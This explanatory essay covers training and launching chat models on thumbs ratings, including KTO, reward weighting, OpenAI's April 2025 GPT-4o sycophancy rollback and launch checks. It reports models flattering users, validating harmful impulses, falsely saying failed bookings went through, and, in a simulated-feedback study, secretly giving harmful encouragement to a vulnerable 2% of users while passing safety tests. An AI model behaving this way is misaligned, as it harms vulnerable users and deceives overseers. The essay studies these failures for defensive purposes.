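In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a reward model trained on one user's data was worse than one trained on everybody's at picking the best of several drafts of a product review. A developer should compare a personal model with a model trained on everybody's data, and also with a simple guess based on the user's past scores. In the study of 90 people in China, such a guess did almost as well as a fuller program.

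Even if a system predicts a user's next click correctly, its personalized answers may not have served that user. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to assess an answer immediately and again after they have acted on it. In a two-week trial, first assessments often differed from later ones. A system with only 40 ratings to learn from would gain more from a few of those later assessments than from the same number of extra thumbs.

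## Using ratings to train and launch models

Misleading ratings can do more harm in training and launch decisions than on a dashboard, where they give a manager the wrong number. Training on them changes the assistant itself, and using them to approve a launch puts the changed assistant in front of all its users. OpenAI used thumbs ratings for both purposes in April 2025 and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

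### From a thumb to a training signal

Most methods of training a model on people's preferences need pairs of answers. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the chosen one usually scores higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model but still needs the pairs. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, and few users rate two answers to the same question.

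One way around this is to train a program to predict the chance that an answer will get a thumbs-up, then use the prediction as a reward signal. The program can score answers that nobody rated, although it has learned only from the ones people did rate. The other way is to learn directly from the single verdicts, as *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point and feel losses more than equal gains.

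KTO starts with a copy of the model and keeps the original for comparison. For each rated answer, it calculates

*r* = log(chance that the new model writes this answer / chance that the old one does)

This is zero at the start and rises as training makes the answer more likely. Each rated answer then adds one of these values to a total, which training tries to make as large as possible:

thumbs-up: *λ*₊ × σ(*β*(*r* − *z*₀))

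thumbs-down: *λ*₋ × σ(*β*(*z*₀ − *r*))

As before, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The two *λ*s set how much each kind of label counts, and *β* sets how steep the curve is. The reference point *z*₀ measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one overall. A thumbs-up therefore adds much only if training has made that answer more likely by a margin larger than this drift.

Answers near the reference point have the most influence on training. When *β*(*r* − *z*₀) reaches 4 or −4, a label has about a fourteenth of its maximum influence, so KTO largely ignores a thumbs-up on an answer that the model now considers very unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage because such labels are often mistakes, though they warn that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

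This protects a model better against stray clicks than against a preference that many users share. At the start of training, *r* is zero for every answer and every label has its full effect. If users regularly press thumbs-up on praise, praise becomes more likely from the first step, and later thumbs-ups on praise won't look like mistakes.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on UltraFeedback, the dataset that Morandi and Viswanathan also used, solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 40.0% after DPO. It still solved 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair, which is closer to what a product collects. With another model, KTO did better than DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. But they took their labels from existing collections of preferences, which they split into good and bad answers. The results show that a model can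 learn from single verdicts, but not whether the verdicts of a product's users are worth learning from.

Ethayarajh and colleagues advise weighting ratings so that the thumbs-ups together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the thumbs-downs. With 86 thumbs-ups for every 14 thumbs-downs, as in the ChatGPT sample, each thumbs-down would count as much as about four to six thumbs-ups. This weighting offsets the difference in quantity but doesn't correct selection bias.

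### How a mixture of signals tips

Developers usually combine thumbs with other reward signals, and the weights can decide which answer scores higher, as in the café example near the beginning. In another invented example, a candid answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on thumbs, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 0.8 − 0.5*w* and 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one third.

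In general, the tipping point is

*w* = gap on the main signal / (gap on the main signal + gap on thumbs)

which is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) here. The same weight can therefore be safe for one kind of question and unsafe for another. If the question is about a quarrel with a sister, the main signal may barely distinguish the two answers, giving them 0.78 and 0.75. The flattering answer then wins as soon as thumbs have about 5% of the weight.

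Training can also turn a small difference in the totals into a large difference in behaviour. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the standard formula for the model that this kind of training would produce if it worked perfectly:

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × exp(total score / *c*)

where *c* is the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gave the flattering answer 20% of the time and the candid one otherwise, and *c* is 0.02.

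| Weight on thumbs | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 35% | 0.625 | 0.64 | 35% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 83% |

Raising the weight from 30% to 40% increases the share of flattering answers from one in twenty to more than four in five. A larger penalty makes the increase smaller. If *c* were 0.1, a 40% weight would produce 31% flattering answers.

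Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. If a team keeps the main signal at a weight of 1 and adds thumbs at 0.3, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.89 to 0.77. The result is the same if the team instead adds a different signal at 0.3, such as whether the user sends another message, that happens to score the two answers the way thumbs do. If the team adds both, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.04 to 0.98.

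### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company wrote on 29 April that the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined changes to how it used feedback, memory and fresher data, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

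The two accounts leave some doubt about how new this was. The first describes thumbs as something the company already used to shape its models. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog on AI, took the second to mean that thumbs had never influenced the model in this way, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting them for years. Neither account explains how the company turned the clicks into scores or how much weight it gave them.

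Before the launch, OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. A small A/B test suggested that the people who tried the new version liked it. Only the hands-on testing by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", raised concerns. Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either, although it had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance.

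The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update that scored well because some testers had a bad feeling about it that they couldn't explain precisely. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It’s Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* describes a user who said they had saved a toaster at the expense of three cows and two cats and asked whether that was right. ChatGPT replied that the choice wasn't wrong, "just revealing". Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam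 Altman, conceded that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

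Users liked the model in the A/B test but complained about it within days of the full launch. OpenAI says only that the test lacked the right signals to detect the problem. An average rating can hide such a problem. Suppose the old version gets 80% thumbs-up, and the new one gets 84% on 95 of every 100 answers but only 40% on the five most grovelling. The new version's overall share is 81.8%, so the test shows a gain, but people post the five bad answers online. A small trial also gives users little time to tire of constant praise.

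OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was a qualitative judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

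### What the episode doesn't establish

OpenAI's explanation of the April update is more cautious than that of the many people who cite it as proof that training on thumbs makes a model sycophantic. In an "early assessment", OpenAI said that each of several changes may have contributed, that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the feedback signal "likely" amplified the shift. It added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. To find out how much the thumbs contributed, OpenAI would have had to train a version with each combination of changes, or eight versions for three changes. It does not report such a comparison in its accounts of the update.

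Sycophancy can also appear in a model before any training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to requests. Only the third stage uses preferences, which come from people or programs. Two of the models then went through a further stage that rewards answers a program can verify. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's stated opinion, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. These are the averages across the three models.

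| Test | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Echoes the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase was in the model OLMo 3, which echoed users' opinions 11.7 points more often after the stage that rewards verifiable answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be a bigger cause than users' preferences.

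That doesn't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause. The preference data for these models didn't come from the thumbs of a live product, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also notes that earlier evidence of sycophancy in models straight after pre-training didn't hold up in a test of OpenAI's pre-trained models. GPT-4o had also been through the early stages of training long before April 2025, and restoring the previous version removed the excess sycophancy, so something in the update caused it. Thumbs are a plausible cause, probably acting on a tendency that the model already had.

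### Training on simulated thumbs

Experiments can isolate the effect of thumbs more cleanly than a product launch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. According to the team's summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the simulated user was usually another copy of Llama, which rated each answer on a ten-point scale from the user's point of view. The researchers labeled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst thumbs-down, trained the model on these labels with KTO, and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

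*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tests four settings in which an answer can please users without serving them. In one, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked answers that encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. In the third, people asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth they asked about politics. Before training, the model behaved well except in some answers about risky choices, but bad behaviour took hold within a few rounds. The trained model encouraged the drug-taking, agreed with extreme political views and told customers that failed bookings had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in that weather.

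The most troubling result came when the researchers made only some of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. This earned the best ratings overall, because those users gave such encouragement a thumbs-up and the others gave it a thumbs-down. The model could use background details to tell the groups apart. In the main experiment these details suggested that a user was gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result held when they didn't.

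This would barely show on a dashboard. If the positive share among the 2% rises from 30% to 90% and nobody else's ratings change, the overall share rises by 1.2 points, which a team would probably take for a modest improvement.

Standard safety measures didn't solve the problem. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, the therapy chatbot still encouraged harm, though its scores on public safety tests improved. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead more often steered customers away from booking, which is harder to notice. Even the most harmful models often showed no change on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the therapy model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. When the researchers let a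 model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These simulations show what can happen when thumbs are the only reward and some users reliably reward bad answers. Real products differ on both counts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, and they call the setup for risky choices unrealistic. Simulated users can also behave very differently from real ones. In conversations studied by Kirk and colleagues, real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, whereas simulated users were more sycophantic from their first reply and became more so over the conversation.

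The direction of the effect is plausible, though. Claude's users rated the riskier conversations more positively than average, and Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred advice that took their side. WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026) reports that the assistants in that study took the user's side 49% more often than people did. Williams and colleagues also point to a study from the same year as their own, in which real people rated a model's answers and training made the model better at convincing them that its wrong answers were right.

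Williams and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated it with real users since. The researchers explain that this would be hard because someone would have to repeatedly release a worsening model to the public to collect its ratings. So the 2% result remains a demonstration on models of up to 27 billion parameters, and how often such targeting happens in products is unknown.

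### After GPT-4o

Many people loved the version of GPT-4o that remained after OpenAI withdrew the April update, so the argument over the model continued. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users organized under the hashtag #Keep4o, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model*. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots and delusions, reports that in October he promised a ChatGPT personality closer to "what people liked about 4o", and that other companies seemed to be moving in the same direction that autumn.

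In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Free users had lost access to the model the previous August, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. If OpenAI counted them in the total, the figure is low partly because they could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025 would be 500,000 people.

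The protest against OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o was loud, but people who sign petitions and post under a hashtag are even less typical of users than people who press thumbs. The campaign #keep4o (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports a petition with more than 20,000 signatures and a study of nearly 1,500 posts about the first withdrawal, in which over a fifth of users called the model a companion. The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI was about to switch off the oldest version still open to software developers, and one campaigner had proposed that the company publish the model's weights so that people could run it themselves.

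These loyal users complicate OpenAI's promise, made after the April update, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Some people were still satisfied with GPT-4o after many months, and one said on Reddit that it had renewed their will to live. Yet Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that the same model features in at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report linking long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides. Such links don't prove that the chatbot caused the deaths, but a measure of lasting attachment would not distinguish companionship from harmful dependence.

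By 2026 OpenAI was describing its aim mostly in terms of choice. In its January announcement, it said it wants to give people more control over how ChatGPT feels to use, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy answers. Adjustable warmth could be a good way to separate tone from substance, since users who like a friendly manner can have it without the developer training everyone's model on their thumbs ratings. It works only if the setting doesn't change the assistant's judgment. A team can check this by giving the assistant the café owner's plan at every level of warmth and seeing whether it still warns about the lunch figure.

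According to Digital Trends, OpenAI also says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with the previous model. This figure is hard to judge without the starting rate, since a fall from 15% of answers to 4% and one from 3% to 0.8% would both qualify. The article also cites supporting findings from outside the company: researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce apparent delusions. It also gives OpenAI's figures for long simulated conversations about self-harm, in which newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Those figures measure compliance in a crisis, and a model could score well on them while still being sycophantic in other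 situations, such as when a user shares a bad business plan.

Users disagree about whether ChatGPT flatters them less. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it replied "I agree with part of that". In a new chat, she said social media had made people lonelier, and it replied "Broadly, yes". One pair of chats proves little, and the evidence may favour the second claim. But testing opposing claims in separate chats is a sound method, and a developer can apply it to thousands of questions.

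### What should block a launch

When ratings fall but experts approve of a model, the ratings shouldn't stop its release if users' written complaints are about correct but unwelcome answers. They should stop it if users report failures that the experts couldn't see, such as the model misunderstanding what they wanted. The harder case is the one OpenAI faced, where ratings were high but experts were uneasy.

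Good ratings can't settle whether an update that worries expert testers is sycophantic. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and testers raise doubts about 60% of those and 20% of the sound ones. Once testers have doubts, the chance that the update is sycophantic is 25%. If sycophantic updates do as well in A/B tests as sound ones, a good result leaves that chance at 25%. If they do better, say with good results 90% of the time compared with 60%, a good result raises it to 33%. Since a good result doesn't lower the chance in either case, the team needs a kind of evidence that flattery can't improve.

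If experts have the power to stop a launch, on these figures they would hold up one sound update in five. They may also dislike a change that users have good reason to want. Their block should therefore be temporary, and the launch should depend on the result of a specific test of their concern.

A release should wait if any of the following is true.

1. The team didn't write down before the A/B test which results would stop the launch. Afterwards, it is too easy to explain away a bad sign when the ratings are good.
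2. An expert tester's doubt is still open. The tester doesn't have to name the fault, only to supply conversations that seem wrong. The team then has a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to work out what they have in common and measure it. Higher ratings don't close the doubt.
3. The new version changes its verdict to suit the user more often than the current one does. The team asks each question twice, with opposite opinions attached, and counts the reversals. To tell a rise from 8% to 12% apart from chance takes about 880 questions for each version, and no users need to be involved.
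4. Ratings have risen, but the outcomes that tone can't change have not. These include whether the code ran, whether the support case reopened, and how people rate the answer once they have acted on it.
5. The experts have read only a random sample. If 2% of users get harmful answers, 150 random conversations would include only about three of theirs. The readers also need a separate sample from people who seem distressed or dependent, and from topics such as health, relationships and money, with plenty of conversations that got a thumbs-up.
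6. The team has changed the weight on thumbs, or added any signal that rewards liking, without training a comparison version that lacks the change. If the testers' doubts disappear with the comparison version, the team should launch that one.
7. The team has tested the changes separately but hasn't run the checks above on the final combination.
8. The team can't undo the release quickly. It should start with a small share of users, keep the old version ready and name the person who can order the switch. That person shouldn't be the one whose targets depend on the ratings.
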